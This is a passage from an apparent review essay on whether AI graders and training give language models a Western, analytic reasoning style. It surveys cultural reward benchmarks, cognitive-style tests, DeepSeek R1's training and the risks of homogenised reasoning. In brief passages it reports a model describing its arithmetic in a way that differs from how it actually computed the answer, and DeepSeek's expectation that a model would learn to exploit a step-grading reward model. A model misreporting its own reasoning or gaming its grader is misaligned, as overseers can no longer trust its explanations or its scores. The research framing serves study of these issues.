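The researchers then edited answers to see what the scores depend on. If a grader is judging the cultural content, its score should change a lot when an edit changes the cultural fact itself, and little when an edit rephrases the answer, removes a label such as "in China" or translates the text. Three of the ten graders showed this pattern. The other seven graders' scores changed more after the superficial edits. The abstract's claim that reward models rely predominantly on surface features holds only for the weaker ones. The test used just 300 questions, all about everyday knowledge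 in three cultures.

As a remedy, Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals. The grader first writes out criteria for what people in the culture would prefer and then chooses between two answers. Its training reward has two parts. One is +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The other measures how much the written criteria help:

help = log P(right choice, given the criteria) − log P(right choice, without them)

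If the criteria raise the probability of the right choice from 0.5 to 0.8, this part is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If they lower it, it is negative. (The published version averages over the tokens of the verdict.)

On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, Think-as-Locals raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.6% to 78.8%. Much of the gain may come from the training data, which included culturally relevant examples. When the researchers retrained an existing method, RM-R1, on comparable data, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. Think-as-Locals scored about three percentage points higher than that, which is the fairest estimate of what the method itself adds.

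CARB tests cultural content, not reasoning style. A grader can correctly identify which gifts are unlucky in China and still score an answer that sorts them into categories above one that explains how the giver, the guest and the occasion relate to each other. A grader can also misidentify the gifts but favor neither answer. A CARB score therefore doesn't show whether a grader has a style gap. Think-as-Locals illustrates the difference, since it makes a grader more sensitive to local customs by having it write an explicit list of criteria.

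## Do language models show a Western cognitive style when tested?

If graders prefer analytic reasoning and training passes that preference on, trained models should look analytic too. Since 2023, researchers have tested models for a cognitive style with the questionnaires and puzzles that psychologists use to compare cultures.

### Two early tests, two answers

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test was the Analysis-Holism Scale, on which people rate 24 statements about attention, causes, change and contradiction from 1 to 7. Higher scores are more holistic. In earlier research, 702 people averaged 4.87 (standard deviation 0.49). GPT-3.5 averaged 5.35, about one standard deviation more holistic, and GPT-4 averaged 5.01, about 0.3 standard deviations more holistic. When asked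 which words belong together, both models chose a relation (trains run on tracks) over a category (trains and buses are vehicles) at least 85% of the time, more often than the average person in most Chinese provinces.

Other answers make these scores harder to trust. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.98 out of 7 on statements about being independent of others and 5.85 on statements about being connected to them. Both are well above the human averages, even though the theory links the first trait to analytic thinking and the second to holistic thinking. A model that agrees with everything would also score high on both.

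In *Which Humans?*, also from 2023, Atari, Xue and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the same kind of word task. They gave 20 sets of three words to OpenAI's GPT more than a thousand times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. GPT came closest to people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, who tend to group by category.

The choice of words may explain the conflict. Carstensen and colleagues found that nearly everyone sees some sets of words as relational and others as categorical, so a test with more relational sets will produce a more holistic score. The comparison by Atari and colleagues is stronger because nearly all their human participants took the same test, while Jin and colleagues had no fixed human norm for theirs.

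Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a large international survey of values. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70 across 49 countries). *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that newer models from DeepSeek and OpenAI also answer a values survey much as Americans do. These are the best-supported findings of a Western leaning, but they concern opinions rather than cognitive style. For example, someone can hold American views on religion and still explain a colleague's lateness by the circumstances rather than by the colleague's character.

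### The same model in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, compared each model's answers in English with its answers in Chinese. They asked GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions 100 times in each language. Three tasks measured cognitive style. The models rated whether people's behaviour came from their personality or their situation. They judged valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as one concluding that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. They also estimated how likely things were to change, for example whether two kindergarteners who fight will be lovers as adults.

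The models answered more holistically in Chinese on all three tasks. They gave more weight to the situation, rejected more of the absurd arguments and expected more change. They also wrote more often that the answer depends on the context, or gave a range instead of one number. In *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, Dolan (2026) quotes Zhang and Lu describing the effects as "medium to large", which by the usual convention means a Cohen's d of around 0.5 to 0.8.

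The difference can affect the advice a model gives. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes GPT choosing between two slogans for an insurance company. It leaned towards "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese and "your peace of mind" when prompted in English.

This is evidence that a model's style varies with the language, but it doesn't show that the style is Western. A model could be more analytic in English than in Chinese and still be more holistic than most Americans in both. The style was also easy to change. When told in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, the models gave answers similar to those they gave in Chinese. In Oyserman's experiments, cues also shifted people's thinking, though by less.

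The study's main weakness is its small number of questions. The absurd arguments and the predictions of change had only four each. Asking four questions 100 times gives a precise average for those four but reveals little about how the model would answer other questions.

### A replication with new questions

*The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) repeated the comparison with four American and four Chinese models, using 30 to 60 items per experiment. Lu and colleagues hadn't released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. Averaged over the eight models, the language made almost no difference.

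| What the models judged | Items | Average language effect (d) | Models with a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people and situations can change | 60 | 0.045 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Causes of a person's behaviour | 30 | 0.021 | Qwen, ERNIE, GPT |
| Logical arguments | 30 | 0.000 | None |
| How a relationship will develop | 30 | −0.004 | Kimi, GPT |

Some of these averages hide effects that cancel out. In the second experiment, the models rated possible causes on a seven-point scale. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while ERNIE's and GPT's were each about 0.18 points lower. The changes in the other five models were tiny and added up to −0.025:

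average change = (0.567 − 0.175 − 0.183 − 0.025) / 8 ≈ 0.02

Other features of the same experiment could hide a language effect. The models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, the kind of cue that had made English answers resemble Chinese ones in the original study. The published averages also appear to pool four statements about each behaviour. If some statements blamed the person and others the situation, a shift from one kind to the other would leave the average unchanged.

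The sample instructions told models not to assume anything about cultural background and to choose the neutral 4 when a scenario lacked detail. A model that follows these instructions closely has little room to show a cultural tendency in either language. Sun and Wang also tested prompts without the role and found no significant difference, but those prompts kept the task instructions.

The experiment on logical arguments is the hardest to interpret. The reported proportions of correct answers are 0.40 and 0.34 for the two types of item, below the 0.5 or so that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. The scores may therefore measure something other than logical accuracy.

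*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined Sun and Wang's objections because they didn't "fundamentally challenge or criticize" the study's conclusions to the extent the journal looks for. That decision has little bearing on who is right. The complaint about four-item tasks is sound. The new experiments show that the language effect doesn't hold under every change of questions and instructions, but they don't show that the original effect was an accident.

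Other research has found that language clearly affects the advice models give. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist to a depressed friend at 81 in English and 72 in Chinese. But this difference could reflect attitudes to therapy rather than a different way of reasoning.

### Origin against language

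In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues varied the model's country of origin and the language of the prompt separately. Kaiping Peng's earlier experiments with Nisbett helped found research on dialectical thinking. The team ran eight tasks, four on cognitive style and four on emotion, 100 times for each combination of model and language. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 answered the questions, and the image generators DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) and iRAG-1.0 (Baidu) drew the pictures.

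| Task | Sign of a holistic style | More holistic model | More holistic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a landscape | More objects | American (11.5 against 8.1) | Chinese (10.7 against 8.9) |
| Describe a scene | More objects mentioned | Chinese (12.3 against 8.7) | English (10.9 against 10.1) |
| Explain why a worker is late | More blame on the group, less on the individual | Unclear, because the Chinese model blamed both more | Chinese, slightly |
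| Group words | More pairs by relation | American (8.1 against 6.0) | Neither (7.1 and 7.0) |

The Chinese model looked much less holistic on word grouping (d = 1.38), but it should have looked more holistic throughout if models inherited their developers' cognitive style. If the language brought out the style, the last column should read "Chinese" in every row.

The tie on word grouping is misleading, though. ERNIE averaged 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The published averages give GPT-4o's scores as well, since each model contributed half the runs in each language:

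GPT-4o in Chinese = 2 × 7.10 − 5.30 = 8.90

GPT-4o in English = 2 × 7.04 − 6.78 = 7.30

GPT-4o made more relational pairs in Chinese, as the mainland students in Ji's experiments did, and the two models' shifts cancelled out. This fits what Lu and colleagues found for GPT but not for ERNIE.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models have an unstable "machine culture" unlike any human one. The instability is real, but it is less distinctive than they suggest. People's scores on different tests of cognitive style barely correlate either, and the study of 11 countries found that they did not consistently show the expected style. Some of the models' inconsistency could also come from the measures. For example, counting the objects in a description gives a high score to any model that writes at length.

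Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about origin in *AI models as cultural beings*. They gave multiple-choice psychological scales to two older versions each of ChatGPT and ERNIE, and found that both largely reflected the norms, values and cognitive tendencies of their home countries. Neither study can separate nationality from other differences between OpenAI and Baidu, because each used one developer per country. Sun and Wang tested four models from each country and found a small difference by origin in their first experiment (d = 0.17) and no reliable difference in the other three.

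### Pictures, captions and word order

*Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (Sabir, Gasper and colleagues, 2025) had models describe photographs in English or Japanese. GPT-4o classified each caption as analytic if it began with the main object and holistic if it began with the background. For one beach photograph, the English caption begins with a parked motorcycle and the Japanese caption with the sand and palm trees.

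On 5,000 everyday photographs, GPT-4o's captions were holistic 20% of the time in English and 29% in Japanese. VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, wrote holistic captions 17% of the time, no more often than GPT-4o did in English. Most captions in both languages were therefore analytic by this measure.

Sabir and colleagues also classified captions that people had written in English, and only 12% were holistic. After machine translation into Japanese, the figure rose to 28%, the same as for a Japanese version they describe as professionally translated. Translation changes the word order, because Japanese usually puts "near a beach" before the motorcycle, but it doesn't change what the writer noticed in the picture. The nine-point gap between GPT-4o's English and Japanese captions is smaller than the increase from translation, so grammar could account for all of it.

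The photograph's subject mattered more than the caption's language. For a set of photographs from Japan, an automatic classifier labeled 58% of GPT-4o's English captions and 73% of its Japanese captions as holistic. The classifier seems to overcount holistic captions. Three native Japanese speakers judged 18% of a sample of GPT-4o's Japanese captions to be holistic, compared with 29% for the classifier.

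### What a score means for a model

The effect sizes in these studies are hard to compare with those from research on people, because each d is calculated from repeated runs of the same program, which tend to give similar answers. Hu and colleagues report d = 0.23 for the effect of language on how much blame the models assigned to the late worker, with averages of 4.74 in English and 4.68 in Chinese and a standard deviation of about 0.28. If people's answers to the same questions had a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.06-point difference would give a d of 0.06. The model's effect can be statistically reliable and still be too small for a reader to notice.

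The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answers more than the language it is written in. In Sun and Wang's first experiment, adding a sentence such as "People often grow, adapt, and change as time passes" raised the models' expectation of improvement by 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching between English and Chinese changed it by only 0.005. The added sentence nearly states the expected answer, but less obvious changes also have large effects.

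Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this for values. They put ten survey questions to 12 models, in English, under 30 differently worded instructions. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

Each variation is measured as a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise in one model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models. For example, 25 of 29 alternative wordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of the world's cultures, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries.

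The figure of 49 is somewhat high because the formula adds the two kinds of noise together. Suppose results vary by 0.6 between runs, 0.6 between wordings and 1 between models. Adding the noise gives a ratio of 1.2, which fails. But independent sources of noise partly offset each other, and the usual way to combine them gives √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85, which passes. The ratio also tests only whether researchers can tell models apart, not whether models as a group lean in one direction. All ten models that answered enough questions to get a position landed on the self-expression half of the map, where English-speaking and Protestant European countries cluster, so this shared leaning is more certain than any single model's position.

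Even a stable score may not measure cognitive style. A person who pairs the monkey with the banana is presumably thinking about what monkeys eat, but a language model may pair them because the two words often appear together in its training text. If so, its relational choices might reveal little about how it would explain a student's falling marks. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people organised concepts in much the same way whether they listed features, picked similar items or rated pairs, while the models' organisation changed with the task. The study used early models, but its results are a reason not to generalise from word grouping to written argument.

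Translation can also change a question's meaning. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, seven models rated humans and AI on various qualities. Their ratings of humans and AI differed reliably on emotional perceptiveness when the prompts were in English, but not when they were in Chinese. But the Chinese phrase means being considerate towards others, so the models may have rated a different quality.

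### Does the written reasoning show how a model got its answer?

A model's reasoning trace may not be a better guide to its style than its ratings of statements, because a model can reach an answer in one way and describe another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described applying the rule taught in schools step by step, adding the units and carrying the one, although it had not computed the sum that way.

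Requiring a model to give reasons doesn't solve this problem. Sun and Wang asked for a justification of every rating to encourage deliberate answers, but their sample format puts the score before the reasoning. A model writes its answer in order, so an explanation written after the score can't affect it, although a model that reasons privately before answering could still have deliberated.

A trace written in Chinese doesn't imply a separate, Chinese way of reasoning either. Although MIT Sloan says that GPT and ERNIE process Chinese prompts directly in Chinese, Hu and colleagues cite research on models' internal workings suggesting that models use largely the same internal components to represent a concept in every language, and turn the result into a particular language later.

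Traces are more informative when the model needs its written intermediate results, as on a long calculation. It doesn't need them to pair two words or rate a statement, which is all that most of the tests in this section required. Researchers can check whether a model relies on its trace by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, a model might explain the student's falling marks and then recommend finding someone else to look after her brother. If researchers delete the sentences about her lack of sleep and the model still gives the same advice, those sentences may have had little effect on it.

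The distinction between how a model writes and how it reasons matters less for training, because graders score the written reasoning and people read it. A bias towards analytic writing would be real even if the computation behind it were neither analytic nor holistic. But an analytic trace is evidence about how a model writes, and finding out how it reasons requires other methods.

### Do models reason like Westerners?

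The evidence does not support the claim that models reason like Westerners. Studies fairly consistently find that models' values lean Western, at least in English. On cognitive style, one early study found GPT more holistic than most people, while another placed it with northern Europeans. In the most direct comparison of an American and a Chinese model, the American one made more relational pairs. Some evidence suggests that GPT is more holistic in Chinese, but the effect varies with the model and the questions. Such a shift would also count against a single Western style that models keep in every language.

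The tests of cognitive style also don't establish that models have no cultural style. They all used models from 2025 or earlier, and most asked for ratings or choices between fixed options. None had readers compare long explanations of the same open-ended problem, written by models and by people from several countries, without knowing who wrote which. Models might be strongly analytic in that kind of writing, which is the kind that reasoning graders score.

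## Does the style come from the reward, the training text or the task?

Today's reasoning models write long traces that split a problem into parts and work through them in order. They could have learned this from a biased grader, from textbooks and worked solutions in their training text, or from trial and error on hard problems, because it works. In the last two cases, a more even-handed grader would change little.

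### Training on answers alone

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1. Its experimental counterpart, R1-Zero, is a useful test of what happens when no grader judges the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A program then compared each final answer with the known result or ran the code on test cases. An equally weighted format reward checked that the reasoning and the answer were in separate marked sections. The reward therefore encouraged R1-Zero to write out its reasoning but didn't specify how to reason.

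During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It checked its work more and tried more alternatives. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often, though longer responses would contain more of them anyway. "Wait" became frequent only after step 8,000 of 10,400. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, so the longer limit may explain part of the change.

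DeepSeek had also tried a process reward model, which grades each step of reasoning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company dropped it because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. DeepSeek also expected the model it was training to learn to exploit the grader, which the company would then have to keep retraining. It left out human examples partly because it thought people's ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

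A reward for correct answers has no style gap, but it can still spread whichever style is more accurate. Suppose that a quarter of a model's answers work step by step and 40% of these are right, while the rest jump to a conclusion and only 10% are right:

average reward = 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175

The step-by-step answers score 0.225 above this average and the others score 0.075 below it, so training makes step-by-step answers more common. They score higher because they are more accurate, and that difference in accuracy comes from the task.

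R1-Zero shows that models can develop long step-by-step reasoning even when the grader gives no extra credit for it. But this evidence covers only problems with checkable answers, where culture is least likely to explain an analytic style.

### People and models on the same problems

If the task shapes the reasoning, traces should look different on different kinds of problem. Li, Kargupta and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), using a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science. They analysed about 192,000 traces from 18 models. They also recorded people thinking aloud over 30 problems and compared the 1,346 transcripts with traces from 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and the researchers adjusted the scores for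 length.

The table shows the average scores for six elements. The last two columns show how the scores change between story problems, which present a calculation within a narrative, and case analyses, which have several points of view and no single right answer.

| Element | People | Models | Change on open cases, people | Change on open cases, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting steps in order | 1.09 | 1.82 | −0.49 | −0.41 |
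| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.11 | 1.69 | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Decomposing and recombining | 0.86 | 1.52 | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Linking ideas in a network | 0.50 | 0.68 | +0.66 | +0.78 |
| Awareness of one's circumstances | 0.62 | 0.51 | +0.66 | +0.79 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.16 | −0.76 |

On open cases, both people and models put less emphasis on the order of steps and linked more ideas through several kinds of relationship at once. The models also broke problems into parts less. This is good evidence that the task affects reasoning style, and it counts against the idea that training has given models one analytic style they apply to everything.

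The task doesn't explain why models score so much higher than people on ordering and decomposition, since both groups solved the same problems. Some of the difference may come from comparing writing with speech, because people who think aloud leave familiar steps unsaid. In one problem, a friend takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant reasons from the hurt this causes, while the model Olmo-3-7B writes that it will break the situation down and then lists possible diagnoses. Both conclude that the friends have different communication styles.

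The comparison can't show whether models reason like people from a particular culture, because Li and colleagues don't report which countries their 236 participants came from. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online service, and excluded six transcripts that weren't in English.

Models typically start building a solution before they have worked out what the problem involves. On problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, 45% of traces begin by reasoning forward from known facts, the most common opening. Li and colleagues associate success with a pattern that begins by picking out the relevant features. If success at these tasks were all that shaped the traces, we would expect that pattern to be the usual one, so something else, such as the training text or the reward, may be contributing.

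Li and colleagues also instructed models to follow the patterns of successful traces. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open problems, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all problems. The gain is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers that GPT-4.1 compared the results with. The instructions may have made the answers more like Claude's without making them better.

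The last row of the table suggests that the style comes partly from the reward. Models checked their steps much less on open cases, while people checked only slightly less. Li and colleagues think models may have learned to check from training on problems with verifiable answers. But worked solutions in mathematics books also contain more checking than essays do, so the training text could have the same effect.

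They also reviewed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 46% made sequential organisation a deliberate part of their research, compared with 12% for causal organisation and 58% for context awareness, the most common element. The researchers searched for papers on each element separately, so the percentages depend partly on the searches. For that reason, and because context awareness was the most common element, the figures aren't evidence that the field as a whole prefers analysis.

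### What a model brings from its training text

Reinforcement learning can only reward reasoning that the model produces. DeepSeek used 512 answers in each step of R1-Zero's training. A way of reasoning that the base model uses once in 100 answers would appear about five times per step. One that it uses once in 10,000 would appear about once every 20 steps, so it would spread slowly at first even if it were very effective. The training text therefore affects which styles appear often enough to be rewarded.

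*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It looked for four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B showed these habits before reinforcement learning and improved much more from it than Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which lacked them. The two models differ in other ways, but when the researchers first gave Llama extra training on text selected for these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen.

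This is strong evidence that earlier training affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. It is weaker evidence about decomposition, because checking and backtracking mattered most in Countdown. Other habits might matter more if the same experiment used essays.

DeepSeek says that the training text for R1-Zero's base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't add these on purpose. R1-Zero therefore isn't an example of a Chinese laboratory developing step-by-step reasoning independently of American models.

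Most of the text was in Chinese and English. English also has the largest share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. But scientists and programmers from many countries publish in English, so English text doesn't record just one culture's reasoning. It also includes novels, sermons and family advice, which may contain a lot of holistic explanation. To find out whether English makes models analytic, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages, with the same amount of mathematics and code in each.

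### Examples as a source of style

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same way, and people checked the results. These examples account for some of R1's style, such as its frequent use of "I" where R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek says that R1's vivid way of thinking mainly reflects the company's design choices.

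The table gives the accuracy of each version on AIME and on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad.

| Version | AIME | Chinese olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: base model, rewards for answers and format | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| Base model after a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Base model after about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% |
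| The same model after more reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% | 78.8% |

For the fourth version, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it only on examples. This version came within two points of the finished R1 on both tests, so a model can learn to reason this way by imitation, without being trained on a reward itself. Reinforcement learning still had an indirect role, because most of the examples were correct solutions written by the third version.

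DeepSeek also filtered these examples for style, removing traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. A connected account written as one long paragraph could therefore be excluded even if its answer was right. For questions outside mathematics and programming, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs and a conversational tone. It also asked for the thinking to begin with the user's whole situation, including unstated needs. This last instruction sounds more holistic than analytic, although DeepSeek's stated aim was to serve users better.

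On these general questions, the helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final response, because DeepSeek wanted to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A separate safety reward model did score the reasoning, but for harmful content. The style of R1's reasoning about a family problem therefore probably comes more from the examples than from any direct scoring of that reasoning. The helpfulness reward could still have affected the style indirectly, because training on a high-scoring response also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

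In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) had a language model label each step of a mathematical trace as remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating or creating. Their sample includes two models of similar size that DeepSeek trained on R1's examples without reinforcement learning, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Alibaba's Qwen. Applying a procedure made up 44.2% of the Llama model's steps and 43.9% of the Qwen model's. Analysing, which includes breaking material into parts, made up 14.1% and 12.8%. At least for these two kinds of step, the examples seem to have mattered more than whether the base model was American or Chinese. The models differed more in evaluating, at 9.3% and 14.1%, perhaps because the Qwen base model specialised in mathematics.

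Most of the reasoning models that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested remembered and understood first, then applied, and evaluated at the end. Four of the seven are R1 or models trained on its traces, so they don't count as independent evidence of a universal order. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was the exception, with more than twice as much remembering as most of the others. The researchers suggest that its training may explain this, but it was also the only model they ran with detailed standing instructions.

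### Comparing a model before and after each stage

Research on cultural topics offers a way to find which stage of training introduces a preference. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models questions such as "What values shape family life?" and let each model choose the place. Apart from countries where people speak the language of the question, Japan and the United States came up most often.

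To trace the source, they asked base models and the finished versions of the same models 1,320 questions in English. For the OLMo family, they could also test an intermediate version that had learned from examples but hadn't yet gone through the later stages of training. They measured how evenly the answers were spread across countries, on a scale from 0 (every answer named the same country) to 1 (an even spread).

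| Model | Base | After examples | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The answers became more concentrated when the models learned from examples, and later training changed the concentration much less. For the other model families, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues could compare only the base and finished versions. Concentration increased in seven of these eight pairs, all except Gemma-2-9B.

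The study measured which countries models mention, not how they reason. A model could mention Japan often and still answer in ranked lists of separate causes. The same method would work for reasoning. Researchers could give every version of a model the same open questions and have readers rate how analytic the answers are. If most of the change again came with the examples, it would make sense to check who wrote and selected them before blaming the reward for cultural bias.

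### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek changed one feature of R1's traces through the reward itself. To stop the mixing of Chinese and English, it added a language reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek's language reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the right language, so a trace with 900 of its 1,000 words in that language scores 0.9, whether or not the answer is correct. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The model kept to one language with the reward, but mixed languages more and more as training went on without it. Adding the reward left accuracy about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming.

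This small experiment is the most direct evidence here that a reward can determine how a trace is written, independently of whether the answer is right. Language is much easier to measure than cognitive style, but a grader that consistently gave analytic traces a small bonus could similarly make a model's traces more analytic.

Keeping to one language might reduce accuracy more in other cases. R1-Zero, which was free to mix languages, scored 88.1% on the Chinese olympiad, compared with 78.8% for R1. This gap doesn't show how much accuracy R1 lost by keeping to one language, because the two models' training differed in many other ways, R1 did slightly better on AIME, and one competition is a small test.

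Written reasoning also helps on questions in other languages, as the chained Chinese questions showed. But accuracy in a language is a poor measure of whether a reasoning style suits its speakers. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems when it reasons in English and 65% when it reasons in Swahili. It has probably read far less Swahili, which could explain the whole difference. DeepSeek says R1 sometimes reasons in English even when the question is in another language, and suggests that R1's base model reasons better in English and Chinese.

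A reasoning trace can also change language without changing style. DeepSeek had a model put each trace into the language of its question, so some of R1's first training examples were translations.

### How to isolate the reward

Li and colleagues propose comparing versions of a model from different points in training to find out where each element of reasoning comes from. That would separate the effect of the training text from that of later stages, but not the effect of the reward from that of the task, because even a reward for correct answers can spread a style.

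The opening section's comparison with a neutral reward, one that has no style gap, would isolate the grader's preference:

effect of the preference = analytic share with the grader − analytic share with the neutral reward

Suppose half of a model's answers are analytic before training, and the share rises to 70% with the neutral reward and 78% with the grader. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 28-point rise to the grader, but the grader's preference added only eight points. The other 20 came from the task and from whatever the model had already learned.

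In mathematics, an answer checker can serve as the neutral reward. Open questions have no checker, but researchers could train two copies of the model with rubrics that differ in one criterion. For the student whose marks have fallen, one rubric would give points for weighing each cause separately, and the other would give the same number of points for explaining how the causes reinforce one another. A third copy, trained with neither criterion, would show which style the remaining criteria encourage. If all three copies became equally analytic, the criterion that differed would have made no difference, and the style would more likely come from the judge, the shared criteria or the model's earlier training.

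Each version would need several training runs, because results vary by chance. Readers from more than one country, rather than a model judge, should then rate the answers to new questions, because a model might have the same preference being tested. The readers should not know which rubric produced each answer.

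## Would such a bias do harm, and what could be done about it?

If an experiment like this one found that a grader's preference had made a model more analytic, the model's users might be worse off, or they might just get answers that are easier to follow. Any harm would depend on whether people pick up a model's habits of reasoning and whether a group loses anything when its members reason alike.

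### The argument for harm

Sourati and colleagues argue that the harm would happen in stages. Developers increasingly treat step-by-step methods as the normal way for a model to reason, so models present their reasoning in that form. Users then come to see that form as good reasoning and adopt it. As more people do so, groups lose the variety of approaches that helps them solve problems.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that users adopt the style. Sourati and colleagues' review cites experiments in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their own opinions, and people who used ChatGPT had more ideas but more similar ones. Neither finding shows that people went on to reason step by step without the model. Sourati and colleagues say only that users "risk" internalising these methods, and they note that no long-term studies track how people's reasoning strategies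 change.

Schools and textbooks also spread standard methods. In the 2026 version of the review, Sourati and colleagues reply that students must work to make a textbook's method their own, while a language model supplies finished reasoning. This difference is real, but it could weaken their argument, since people who leave the reasoning to a model may never learn its style.

To argue that variety is valuable, they cite a 2004 paper by Hong and Page for the claim that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals. The paper's title says only that diverse groups "can" do so, and its evidence comes from a mathematical model and simulations, not from groups of people.

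The basic idea is sound, though. Suppose five people vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than any one of them:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five solvers are each right 70% of the time and make the same mistakes because they share a method, a vote among them is still right only 70% of the time. But if the shared method is right 90% of the time, they do better by all using it. Losing variety is therefore most harmful when the common method is no better than the ones it replaces, or when it fails on a whole class of problems. Sourati and colleagues give an example of such a failure, in which step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o four times slower to learn the right labels for vehicles classified by a rule with a few exceptions.

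They also concede that variety has drawbacks. People who reason very differently find it harder to coordinate, and a standard language can reduce prejudice against dialects.

### Indian and American writers

The most direct experiment on cultural convergence measured writing, not reasoning. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had only ever lived in one country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered suggestions to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans as they typed. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

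The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). A program trained to tell Indian from American authors was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, while always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. The email task didn't involve food or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed more than people's choice of topic.

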